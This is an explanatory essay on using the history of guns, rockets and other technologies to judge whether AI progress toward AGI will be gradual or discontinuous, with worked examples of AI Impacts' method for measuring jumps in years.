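# Historical analogies for AI progress: what guns, rockets and explosives show about incremental and discontinuous technology

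## What is being compared, and what counts as a discontinuity

Historical analogies for AI progress use the record of older technologies, such as guns, rockets, aeroplanes and explosives, to predict how artificial intelligence will develop. Some people point to firearms, which improved over centuries, and expect AI to improve in much the same way. Others point to the atomic bomb, which was far more powerful than any earlier explosive. People who use these analogies disagree about whether the AI that matters most will be a further development of today's systems or a different technology, and whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly.

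Three terms recur in this debate. Today's best-known AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train them further on particular tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks of it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain and expects it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

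### A different technology, or a sudden one

The dispute involves two separate questions, whether the technology will be different and whether it will arrive suddenly. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs the company AMI Labs, expects a different technology but gradual progress. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his view that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models. His reason, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), is that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. He also holds that AI evolves gradually, in many fields at once, so no superhuman AI will appear overnight and rule humanity, according to the Korean-language report *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling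 Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that AI will advance suddenly. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his 2008 description of a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". It also quotes his colleague Rob Bensinger, who says people at MIRI tend to see AGI as more novel, and more dependent on new insights, than Paul Christiano does. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky at length on this question in 2021, expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. In economic terms, he expects AI to bring something like 50% growth in world output years before it brings 100%.

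Some people also defend the remaining combination, a jump without any new technology. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, explains the reasoning. Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that present-day deep learning already contains, so that only more computing hardware is needed. AI Impacts notes that this would ordinarily suggest gradual progress, but some people still argue for a sudden rise.

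How much a technology must change before it counts as a different one is a matter of judgment. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis says today's systems still lack continual learning, memory and more dependable reasoning. Engineers may be able to add all of these to an LLM, or they may need another design, and his forecast of human-level AI in 2028 or 2029 is compatible with either. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) makes a conceptual distinction between scaling models and data and "technological paradigm shifts", treating them as separate pathways from AGI to superintelligence.

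### Five terms for technical change

A *new principle* is a different physical or computational way of doing a job. A candle lights a room by burning wax, while an electric bulb does it by heating a wire. A device that uses a new principle isn't necessarily better, and may well start out worse than the device it later replaces.

A *discontinuity* is a new record far beyond what the earlier trend predicted. If a runner who has cut five seconds a year from her best time over ten kilometres then cuts two minutes in a single race, she makes twenty-four years of her usual progress in that race. Incremental progress is improvement in steps that are small against the earlier trend. Either can occur with or without a new principle. Transatlantic cables went from carrying electric current in copper to carrying pulses of light in optical fibre, yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*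 (2015) found no jump in total bandwidth across the ocean equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

A *change in growth rate* is a lasting rise or fall in the speed of improvement. Someone who moves her savings from an account that pays 1% to one that pays 4% is no richer that day, but her balance grows faster from then on. Writers on AI classify such changes differently, which often causes confusion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden step in either capability or its *rate* of improvement as a discontinuity, whereas AI Impacts records changes of rate separately. Steps in capability and changes in growth rate both differ from progress that is merely fast. World economic output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens continuously, though on the scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks like a sudden break.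 Christiano would still call that one continuous trend, and he expects AI to continue it at a faster pace.

A *ceiling* is a limit that a method cannot pass, no matter how much people improve it. At sea level, water in an open pan boils at 100 °C, and a bigger flame makes it boil away sooner but doesn't make it hotter. A pressure cooker gets the water hotter by sealing in the steam. Getting past a ceiling takes a different method, but we can't predict from the ceiling alone when that method will arrive or how large the improvement will be.

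A *threshold effect* is a sudden record set when steady progress on one property first makes a device usable for the task that people measure. Suppose a girl can get to the far side of a pond in ten minutes by walking round it. She is learning to swim, and every week she manages a few metres more. On the day she can first swim the whole width, her fastest crossing drops from ten minutes to two. A chart of her crossing times would show a sudden jump that day, even though her swimming had improved steadily.

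### Measuring a jump in years

Any comparison of ships with explosives needs a common unit for the size of a jump, and AI Impacts uses years. The question it asks of a new record is how long the old trend would have taken to get there. The procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes in full, starts with a choice of trend. A researcher looks at the earlier records and decides whether they rose by a constant amount each year (a linear trend) or by a constant percentage (an exponential one). The researcher then works out the value that the trend predicted for the date of the new record, and divides the excess over that prediction by the old yearly rate. For a linear trend this comes to the same thing as:

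size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last record

In an invented example, the brightest searchlight in a country gives 100 units of light in 1900 and 200 units in 1950. In 1960 an engineer builds one that gives 800. A linear trend through the first two records rises by 2 units a year and predicts 220 units for 1960. The new searchlight exceeds that by 580 units, which puts it 290 years ahead of the trend (580 divided by 2).

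If the trend is exponential, the record had been doubling every fifty years. Going from 200 to 800 takes two doublings, or a hundred years of progress at that rate, but only ten years had passed, so the lamp was 90 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, so whether the lamp's jump counts as moderate or large depends on the choice of curve.

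More data would not necessarily settle the choice between a linear and an exponential trend. For 1925 the linear trend gives 150 units and the exponential trend about 141, so a surviving report of "some 145 units" would fit either fairly well. AI Impacts uses rules of thumb here. It treats a series as linear if it does not curve upward, and leans toward an exponential where the shape is ambiguous. It takes the old rate as the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, rather than fitting a line through all the points. It keeps the old trend after a single jump and accepts that a faster period has begun only if a second jump follows. It also subtracts the elapsed years from the years of progress a jump represents, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once does not count as having jumped.

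In real cases, the measured size of a discontinuity can depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was far larger than other ships of its day. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. Against an exponential trend in those warships, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead. But the warships' growth was closer to hyperbolic, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Nuño Sempere found the same problem in an independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, where two ways of estimating one jump in 1931 gave 11 years and 40.5 years. Sempere concludes that whether any point is a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate.

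For this reason, AI Impacts also judges the quality of the trend. If the earlier records are sparse or scattered, it is not very surprising when a new one misses whichever line a researcher drew through them. A *robust discontinuity* is a jump that a researcher judges to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. AI Impacts acknowledges that this judgment is subjective, but a figure of several hundred years means little without it.

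Before calculating the size of a discontinuity, researchers must also choose what to measure and whether to count things that never existed before. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, the possible measures AI Impacts lists include cotton per worker per day, the cost of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers. A machine could improve greatly on one of these and barely change another, so the claim that a technology jumped is incomplete unless it names the measure. As an example of something new, the first scooter of some brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. AI Impacts excludes such cases because it considers them common and uninteresting.

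That exclusion matters for AGI, because the first AGI would also be the first of its kind. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability nearly always serves some older purpose on which people had already made progress, such as turning resources into profit, and that a real jump would show up in measures of that progress. It concedes that it may not have examined such broad measures properly. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises a different worry about trend lines. Extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but the line does not show what will happen in the world once it reaches a certain height, which is what people usually want to know. AI's effects could change abruptly at some point even if the curve stayed perfectly smooth.

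### When an analogy holds

Even if sound measurements show that an older technology improved suddenly or gradually, an argument is still needed to connect that fact to AI. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Paul Bartha, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form of such an argument. A *source* resembles a *target* in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is the gun or the bomb, the target is AI, and the further feature is a gradual or sudden rise in performance.

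By itself, this form permits far too many bad arguments. The encyclopedia article borrows an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often live in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do. Adding similarities does not help if they are irrelevant, and a similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold hinders life, so the earlier Mars is the better candidate.

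Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, distinguished two kinds of relation in arguments from analogy. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between source and target. Vertical relations connect properties within the source or within the target, as when the heat of a flame makes water boil. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so the shared properties must be causally connected in the source to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. For a time, physicists reasoned fruitfully about heat by comparing it with a flowing fluid. But a fluid is conserved as it flows, and when heat turned out not to be, the analogy became unacceptable in Hesse's view, however many resemblances remained.

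Bartha thinks that Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the "electrical fluid". He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, and it was a good argument anyway. Bartha therefore asks for a clear connection of some kind in the source, which he calls *prior association*, and for reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which he calls *potential for generalization*. For the history of technology the connection will nearly always be causal, and the two accounts then come to much the same test:

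1. The known case must contain a relation that produced the outcome.
2. Nothing essential to that relation may be missing from the new case.

A common argument about AI is that technologies usually improve gradually, so AI will too. This fails the first part of the test because it includes an outcome but not what produced it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why improvement is usually gradual. Nearly all technologies combine many smaller inventions, and people can usually get fairly good results without some of them. A team that could do something well in a year could do it slightly less well a little sooner, so rough versions come before good ones and the best performance improves in small steps. The second part of the test is then whether general intelligence also consists of many parts that are useful separately. Anyone who believes in a single simple algorithm for intelligence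 will say no and reject the analogy for that reason. AI Impacts finds this belief weakly supported, because people have invented many simple things before and large jumps have been rare, but it considers the question open.

An analogy that passes both parts may still give only modest support. The encyclopedia article distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more probable from those that merely show it is worth investigating, and many analogies in science are meant to do only the second. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, calls arguments by analogy much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. AGI forecasting fits Easwaran's observation that people typically turn to analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better.

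The statistical alternative is to collect a group of past technologies, the *reference class*, and count how often large jumps occurred among them, the *base rate*. AI Impacts did its survey partly to find a base rate. Its researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they offer their count as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, not as an estimate for technology at large. The problem of relevance remains, because someone must first decide that AI belongs in the same class as bridges, superconductors and transatlantic cables.

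## From the bow to the gun: a new principle that began worse than the old one

Guns are the usual example of a technology that improved step by step. They also worked on a new principle, and for a long time they were worse than bows at much of what an archer could do.

### Muscle and gunpowder

A bow is a spring that an archer loads by hand. Pulling the string bends the two limbs, which store the work of the archer's arms, and letting go passes part of that energy to the arrow. The force needed rises from nothing to its full value, the draw weight, as the string comes back. If it rises evenly, the average force is half the draw weight, so:

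stored energy = ½ × draw weight × draw length

English longbows found with the Mary Rose, a warship of Henry VIII that sank in 1545, had draw weights of 100 to 180 pounds (about 445 to 800 newtons), according to World Archery's *The history of the English longbow*. *The Asian war bow* (Nieminen, 2011) gives a rule of thumb that a bow made from a single piece of wood must be about 2.3 times as long as its draw. A longbow was about as tall as its archer, so a bow of 1.75 metres allows a draw of about 76 centimetres. At a draw weight of 150 pounds, it stores roughly 250 joules (a joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre). The true figure is somewhat lower because the string is already a little way out from the grip before the archer pulls it.

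The arrow gets only part of the energy stored in the bow, because the limbs are also moving when it leaves the string and keep some of the energy. In Nieminen's formula, the arrow receives the stored energy divided by 1 + f²M/m, where m is the arrow's mass, M the limbs' mass, and f the limbs' speed as a fraction of the arrow's. A heavier arrow therefore takes a larger share but flies more slowly. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) lists a longbow of about 1180 that shot a 102-gram arrow at 47 metres per second, which works out at 113 joules. Nieminen thinks that even 100 joules takes an extremely powerful bow.

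In a gun, powder burns into hot gas, which expands and pushes the ball along the barrel. The soldier loads and aims, but the energy comes from a chemical reaction. *Material Culture and Military History* (Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, 1995) reports test firings of fourteen old guns from the armoury at Graz in Austria, the earliest from 1571. One ordinary musket, which a gunsmith had converted to a flintlock around 1700, fired a 32-gram ball at 451 metres per second with 10.7 grams of powder. The ball carried 3,271 joules, nearly thirty times as much as the arrow. Each gram of powder gave the ball about 300 joules, more than an archer stored in a 150-pound bow at full draw. The testers used modern black powder. Older powder may have been weaker, but it is unlikely to have been thirty times weaker.

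The energy a bow can store depends on its draw length and draw weight. The length of an archer's arms limits the draw length, and strength and technique limit the draw weight. Training can raise the draw weight somewhat, but storing 3,000 joules over a 76-centimetre draw would require nearly 1,800 pounds, ten times the draw weight of the heaviest bow from the Mary Rose. A crossbow can have a higher draw weight than a bow because its user can bend it with both arms or a winch and let a catch hold the string. But a person must still supply all the energy, and a stronger crossbow takes longer to bend.

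A gunner who wants more energy can add powder and use a thicker barrel. The most powerful gun in the Graz tests weighed 18 kilograms, burned 20 grams of powder a shot and reached almost 7,000 joules. Guns have limits, including recoil, the weight a soldier can carry and the top speed of a gas-driven projectile, but their energy doesn't depend on how much work a soldier can do in one pull of a bowstring.

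### Slow, short-ranged and inaccurate

The early gun's one great advantage was the energy of its shot. Kott and colleagues assembled data on more than 120 infantry weapons from the past thousand years. The table shows eight of them, with energies calculated from the projectile's mass and speed. The handgonne was a simple metal tube that a soldier could carry, and the arquebus (or harquebus) was the lighter forerunner of the musket.

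| Weapon | Year | Energy (J) | Shots per minute | Effective range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 113 | 5 | 75 |
| Crossbow | 1250 | 85 | 2 | 75 |
| Handgonne | 1350 | 420 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Arquebus | 1455 | 800 | 1 | 50 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 3,120 | 1 | 75 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3,350 | 3 | 75 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 1,890 | 7 | 270 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1,660 | 700 | 550 |

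The handgonne hit nearly four times as hard as the longbow, but had a third of the range and a tenth of the rate of fire. The gap in rate of fire may have been wider, since *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* (DeVries, 1997) mentions English archers shooting ten flights of arrows a minute, twice the rate in the table. The Brown Bess, which came more than five centuries after the longbow, had the same effective range and still fired more slowly.

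Musket balls also lost energy quickly in flight. The ball left the Graz musket at 451 metres per second but had slowed to 287 after 100 metres, losing about 60% of its energy. To measure accuracy, the testers clamped each gun to a frame, which removed any error by the shooter, and fired at a target the size of a standing man. At 100 metres most of the muskets hit it only about half the time. They were inaccurate because a round ball picks up a random spin in a smooth barrel, which makes it swerve in the air like a sliced tennis ball.

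Rifling, a set of spiral grooves in the barrel, removes the problem in principle by giving the projectile a steady spin, but it did not always help. Of the three rifled muskets at Graz, one hit the man-sized target 83% of the time, another hit it only 53% of the time, and the third scattered its shots so badly that the testers cancelled its trial. A bullet that fits the grooves tightly is also hard to ram down from the muzzle.

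The investigators also found no significant ballistic improvement between the oldest and youngest Graz guns, which were some two centuries apart. In the second half of the article by Krenn and colleagues, the historian Bert Hall uses this finding to dispute Geoffrey Parker's claim that firearms became more effective and more reliable during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The tests are good evidence about barrels and balls, but they can't settle whether reliability improved, because the testers fired the guns electrically and bypassed the original locks. The improvements of those centuries were largely in the locks. According to Sandboxx's *8 revolutions in firearms technology that changed warfare*, the flintlock of the seventeenth century was simpler, cheaper and more reliable than earlier mechanisms, and the percussion cap that replaced it worked in almost any weather.

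### Why armies switched

Armies adopted guns before guns outperformed bows on every measure. Nieminen writes that the longbow was still decisive for the English at Flodden in 1513 but no longer mattered as a weapon of war by 1622. In his old history *The Crossbow*, Ralph Payne-Gallwey dates the start of the longbow's decline to about 1540, when he says it was just as effective as any handgun, and blames a lack of practice during the peaceful reign of Elizabeth I. But her reign began only in 1558, and Payne-Gallwey cites a 1549 sermon in which Bishop Latimer already lamented the decline.

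He was probably right that practice mattered. Archaeologists have tentatively identified some of the archers on the Mary Rose by a malformation of the shoulder blade, which they attribute to pulling very heavy bows since childhood. A ruler could not raise an army of such archers in a season, but a recruit could learn to use a musket fairly quickly. Nieminen considers this difference in training, along with other social and economic factors, more important than military effectiveness until rifles with metal cartridges arrived. Chinese history supports this view. China's governments could draw on many trained archers, especially from neighbouring nomadic peoples, and its armies used bows alongside firearms for almost a thousand years. Japan fits this view less well, because it also had a strong tradition of military archery, yet the matchlock musket quickly displaced the bow. Nieminen notes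 that the Japanese war bow was a short-range weapon for piercing armour, so the musket competed with it directly, and that Japan soon made muskets in large numbers.

Cost is another likely reason. Hall says an early gun cost less than half as much as a crossbow. That would help explain why guns replaced crossbows, but not why they replaced the longbow, which was also cheap. Hall concludes that technical performance could never have been the main reason for the spread of early guns.

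Politics could also keep a good weapon out of use. Allen and Leeson (2015) consider the longbow better than the crossbow, and in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* they ask why only England relied on it while France and Scotland kept to the crossbow. They argue that adopting the longbow required a ruler to train many subjects with a cheap weapon, and rebellious nobles could then make use of those men. In their view, only England was stable enough to take the risk. Their theory concerns bows, not guns, but it gives a reason not to judge a weapon's performance by its popularity.

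The comparison between bow and gun stayed open for a remarkably long time. On 11 February 1776, a date that Christie's gives in its description of the signed letter, Benjamin Franklin wrote to General Charles Lee to recommend bows and arrows for the American army. They were "good weapons, not wisely laid aside", in the words that Futility Closet's *Battle Tech* (2012) quotes along with his six reasons:

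1. A man can shoot as accurately with a bow as with a common musket.
2. He can shoot four arrows in the time it takes to load and fire one bullet.
3. Smoke from his own side does not hide his target.
4. The sight of arrows coming frightens and distracts the enemy.
5. An arrow in any part of the body puts a man out of action until someone removes it.
6. Bows and arrows are easier to supply.

The Graz results make his claim about accuracy plausible. His ratio of four arrows to one shot looks generous to the bow when the musketeer is a trained soldier with a Brown Bess, even if the archer shoots ten arrows a minute. His reasons leave out the years it takes to train an archer, which is probably the strongest objection to his plan. He was also writing during a musket shortage. *Bows and Arrows* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2013) explains that the colonies could not make nearly enough muskets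 for a large army. He recommended pikes in the same letter. Still, more than three hundred years after the arquebus appeared, a leading scientist could argue for the bow largely on its performance.

### The breech-loader

A year later in the same war, British troops began using a rifle that Major Patrick Ferguson had designed to load at the breech, the rear of the barrel, instead of the muzzle. It fired about seven rounds a minute, according to American Battlefield Trust's *A Glossary of Small Arms Across Three Wars*, but gunsmiths made only about 200 of them. Breech-loading looks like a good candidate for a sudden advance, since soldiers no longer had to ram each bullet down a long barrel.

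AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) checked this and found that a jump in rate of fire was unlikely. It puts both the Ferguson and the Dreyse needle gun, a Prussian breech-loader of 1841, at about six rounds a minute. Well-trained British soldiers of Ferguson's time could already fire four rounds a minute with a muzzle-loading musket, and an elite company could fire five. Revolvers, some older than the Ferguson, fired at least as fast as breech-loaders. AI Impacts calls these findings initial impressions and had too few figures to plot a trend, so the result is weak evidence for gradual progress by the standard of the previous section.

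It also leaves out much of what made breech-loaders useful. A soldier could reload one while lying down, and it could take a tight-fitting bullet without slow ramming, so he no longer had to choose between a quick musket and an accurate rifle. AI Impacts did not look into military strength as a whole, and The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) points out that rate of fire is only one of several measures of a weapon's power to do damage. Effective range may be the more interesting measure. The table lists it as 75 metres for both the longbow and the Brown Bess of 1722, and 270 metres for the Berdan rifle of 1870. Eight weapons are too few to show whether range rose in one leap or several steps, but the percussion cap, the Minié ball (a bullet that made rifles practical for ordinary infantry) and the Dreyse all appeared between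 the 1820s and the 1840s, which suggests several.

### Guns as the normal case for AI

Sammy Martin's 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as an example of how technology normally develops. He grants that the first guns were worse than crossbows, and that the arquebus was easier to use and more damaging but slower and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. Individual inventions appeared quickly, he says, but overall progress was roughly continuous, even though it sped up a great deal in the industrial revolution. He contrasts guns with aircraft and nuclear weapons, where he finds jumps, and concludes that we should expect steady progress from a technology, including AI, unless we have a specific reason not to. The essay gives no source for its history of guns, and one commenter asked what it was based on.

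The data of Kott and colleagues offer some support. No single property of small arms improved steadily over the centuries, so *Discovering a Regularity* combines four of them into one score:

score = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

Here V is the projectile's speed in metres per second, D the effective range in metres, M the projectile's mass in kilograms and R the number of shots per minute. For the weapons in the table, the formula gives the longbow 29, the handgonne 5, the arquebus 70 and the Brown Bess about 1,100. On this measure, the gun overtook the bow between 1350 and 1455, by a modest margin. Across the whole collection, the score follows a smooth, accelerating curve from 1200 to the present.

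That smoothness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the exponents to make the scores fit a smooth curve. Of the five types of curve they tried, the best statistical fit has a break in 1832, after which growth is faster. They preferred an unbroken curve that was simpler and better at predicting later weapons from earlier ones. Martin's remark about the industrial revolution is therefore reasonable, but the data don't show whether growth sped up suddenly or gradually.

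Measuring the energy of each shot gives a different answer. Nieminen thinks that bow-makers had reached a highly optimised design by 600 BC or earlier, and that further significant improvement required modern materials. If the energy of a bow shot had barely risen for so long, the handgonne's 420 joules would count as thousands of years of progress at the old rate. This discontinuity is not robust, because the calculation divides by a rate close to zero and the older record is thin. Armies also did not keep increasing the energy of their shots. The modern assault rifle in the table fires a bullet with half the energy of a musket ball.

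The case supports Martin on performance, at least for weapons judged as a whole, but it does not show that performance rose because people kept improving one kind of device. Burning powder replaced muscle in the middle of the record, and the composite curve has no break there because the gun started below the bow and improved at an ordinary pace until it passed it. Soldiers could keep using bows while guns were worse, so the best available weapon never got worse. A new principle produces a sudden jump in performance only if it is already far ahead when people can first use it for the task.

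People made and improved guns for generations before they were better than bows, because even poor guns pierced armour and needed little training. An analogy with AI would have to preserve this causal relation. If a successor to today's language models is useful for something while it is still worse than them at most tasks, it could arrive just as gradually. If it does nothing useful until it is nearly complete, or if a company develops it in secret until it is far ahead, guns are the wrong comparison. Either way, we can't infer from a smooth record of AI performance that the next system will work like the last one.

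### What someone could have known in 1450

An observer in 1450 had no concept of kinetic energy, but could have seen that the bow was near its limit, because archers' arms were not getting longer and craftsmen had been refining bows for two thousand years. Guns were improving, with energy, range and rate of fire each roughly doubling between the handgonne of 1350 and the arquebus of 1455 (see table). The observer could also have seen the damage guns did to armour. Nieminen reports that a steel plate two millimetres thick stops most arrows, but that stopping a 2,000-joule musket ball takes more than five millimetres. Nieminen also cites an account of a Mongol siege in 1232 that already described guns that could pierce any armour.

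Extending those doublings would have correctly predicted that guns would overtake the longbow, but too early. At that pace, guns would have matched the longbow's range by about 1515, but the first gun in the table with a range of 75 metres dates from 1595. They would have matched its five shots a minute by about 1700, but soldiers in the 1770s were still firing three or four. The same method would have put their range at nearly 300 metres by 1722, about four times what the Brown Bess achieved. Smooth barrels had their own limit on accuracy, which nobody in 1450 had much reason to suspect.

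In 1450, the safest inference was that the bow had little room left to improve, because the length of the archer's arm limited how far it could be drawn. To argue the same about language models, a critic would need to identify a limit that follows as directly from how they work. A list of things they currently do badly is not enough, because the arquebus also did several things badly at first and later improved.

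## Guns and rockets: how high each can reach

Gunpowder freed weapons from the limits of an archer's arms, but guns have a limit of their own, which is on speed. A gunner with a strong enough barrel can add powder and fire a heavier shell. He can't make the shell go as fast as he likes, because the gas behind it has to keep up. That also limits how high a gun can shoot. Leaving air resistance aside, an object needs this speed at the Earth's surface to get away for good without a further push:

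escape speed = √(2 × gravity × Earth's radius) = √(2 × 9.8 m/s² × 6,371 km) ≈ 11.2 km/s

The Graz musket fired at 0.45 km/s, about a twenty-fifth of that.

### Why a shell cannot outrun its gas

When a shell starts to move, it leaves a little more room behind it. The nearest layer of gas moves into that room and thins out, so its pressure drops. The next layer then moves up behind it, and so on back toward the closed end of the gun. Seigel (1965), in *The Theory of High Speed Guns*, calculates how much push the shell loses in this way. The charge has to accelerate its own gas as well as the shell, and the faster they go, the less pressure is left over. In an idealised gun, with a long chamber as wide as the barrel and all the powder burned before the shell moves, the pressure behind the shell is:

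pressure = starting pressure × (1 − (γ − 1)v/2c)^(2γ/(γ − 1))

Here v is the shell's speed and c is the speed of sound in the hot gas before it expands. The heat-capacity ratio, γ (gamma), is the heat it takes to warm the gas by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat it takes at constant volume. The pressure falls to zero when the shell reaches this speed:

maximum speed = 2c/(γ − 1)

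By then the gas has turned all its heat into motion and can't push any more, however long the barrel is.

As a rough example, sound travels at about 1.1 km/s through powder gas at 3,000 kelvin (about 2,700 °C) with a γ of 1.25 and molecules that average 25 times the mass of a hydrogen atom. This makes the theoretical maximum speed about 9 km/s. But the pressure behind the shell falls to 14% of its starting value by 1.6 km/s and to about 0.3% by 4 km/s, where friction and the air in front of the shell can easily cancel its push. Seigel says that projectiles rarely, if ever, exceed half the theoretical maximum. Gilreath, Fristrom and Molder, in *The Distributed-Injection Ballistic Launcher* (1988), say the best experiments generally reach 30 to 40% of it. They put the practical limit for powder guns at about 4 km/s, which is half the speed of a low orbit and little more than a third of escape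 speed.

Adding more of the same powder does not raise a gun's theoretical maximum speed, because that depends on the speed of sound in the gas, which varies with temperature and molecular weight but hardly at all with density (Higgins, 1999, *Deep-undersea gas-gun launchers*). Extra powder does raise the pressure, but the barrel and shell can withstand only so much. A longer barrel brings diminishing returns, since even under constant pressure the shell's speed rises only with the square root of the barrel's length. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired at 1.6 km/s from a barrel of about 30 metres. Reaching 11.2 km/s with the same shell and average pressure would take a barrel 48 times as long, almost a kilometre and a half, and powder gas could not sustain that pressure over such a length.

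In Jules Verne's 1865 novel *From the Earth to the Moon*, three men travel in a nine-tonne capsule fired from a 275-metre gun. According to Gilreath and colleagues, members of the German Society for Space Travel checked his design about sixty years later, mostly for fun, and estimated that the capsule would go 30 metres.

### Why a shell needs a second push

A low orbit requires a little less than 8 km/s, but a gun that could fire at that speed still couldn't put a satellite into orbit by itself. Once a shell is above the air, only gravity acts on it. Below escape speed, its path is an ellipse around the centre of the Earth that, if we ignore the air, passes back through the muzzle of the gun. Part of the ellipse therefore always lies at or below the muzzle's height, and a shell that starts upward hits the ground before it completes one lap. A shell fired level would have to travel through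 the densest air. Firing faster makes the ellipse longer but does not lift its low end clear of the ground, and above escape speed the shell never comes back.

To reach a lasting orbit, a shell fired from a gun needs another push when it is already high. A gun-launch design on the National Space Society's website therefore gives the shell a small rocket motor that fires at apogee, the highest point of the flight.

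### The rocket equation

A rocket carries its propellant with it, so the gas that pushes it starts out moving at the rocket's own speed. Because the gas does not have to catch up with the rocket, the limit on guns does not apply.

To see how fast a rocket can go, suppose it throws a small part of its mass out of the back. The rocket gains as much forward momentum as the exhaust gains backward, so:

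small gain in speed = exhaust speed × (mass thrown out ÷ mass of rocket)

Throwing out 1% of the mass adds 1% of the exhaust speed. Throwing out 1% of what remains adds the same amount again, although it uses slightly less fuel because the rocket is now lighter. Equal gains in speed thus come from equal percentage cuts in mass, and adding up many tiny steps gives a natural logarithm:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

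Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this equation in 1903. It sets no maximum speed. A rocket can go faster than its own exhaust if it weighs more than 2.72 times as much full as empty. But each further gain of one exhaust speed multiplies the required ratio of full to empty weight by 2.72 again, so high speeds soon require far more propellant.

A 100-tonne rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s might carry 90 tonnes of propellant (fuel and the oxygen to burn it), 9 tonnes of tanks and engines, and 1 tonne of payload. Burning all the propellant in one stage reduces its mass from 100 tonnes to 10, so it gains 3 × ln 10, or 6.9 km/s. That is too little to reach orbit, even before losses to gravity and air. To gain 11.2 km/s, the rocket would have to weigh 42 times as much with its propellant as without it, which would leave only 2.4 tonnes for tanks, engines and payload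 together.

Engineers can do much better by splitting the same rocket into two stages:

1. The first stage has 80 tonnes of propellant and 8 tonnes of tanks and engines. Its burn takes the whole rocket from 100 tonnes to 20, and the gain is 3 × ln 5, or 4.8 km/s.
2. The rocket drops the empty first stage, which leaves 12 tonnes.
3. The second stage burns its 10 tonnes of propellant. The mass falls from 12 tonnes to 2, and the gain is 3 × ln 6, or 5.4 km/s.

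The total is 10.2 km/s, enough for a low orbit with about 2 km/s to spare for losses. The propellant, hardware and payload are the same as before, so the extra 3.3 km/s comes entirely from not having to accelerate empty tanks. These proportions are realistic. According to Gilreath and colleagues, the space shuttle weighed more than 1.8 million kilograms at lift-off, of which almost 1.6 million was propellant and about 1% was payload.

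### The altitude record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) tracks the greatest height any man-made object has reached above its launch site. It finds six jumps of more than ten years' progress since 1783.

| Year | Object | Height (km) | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 | 1,032 |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.28 | 1,693 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun shell | 42.3 | 227 |
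| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 | 120 |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 | 11 |
| 1957 | Pellets from a rocket | 864,000 after one day | 35 |

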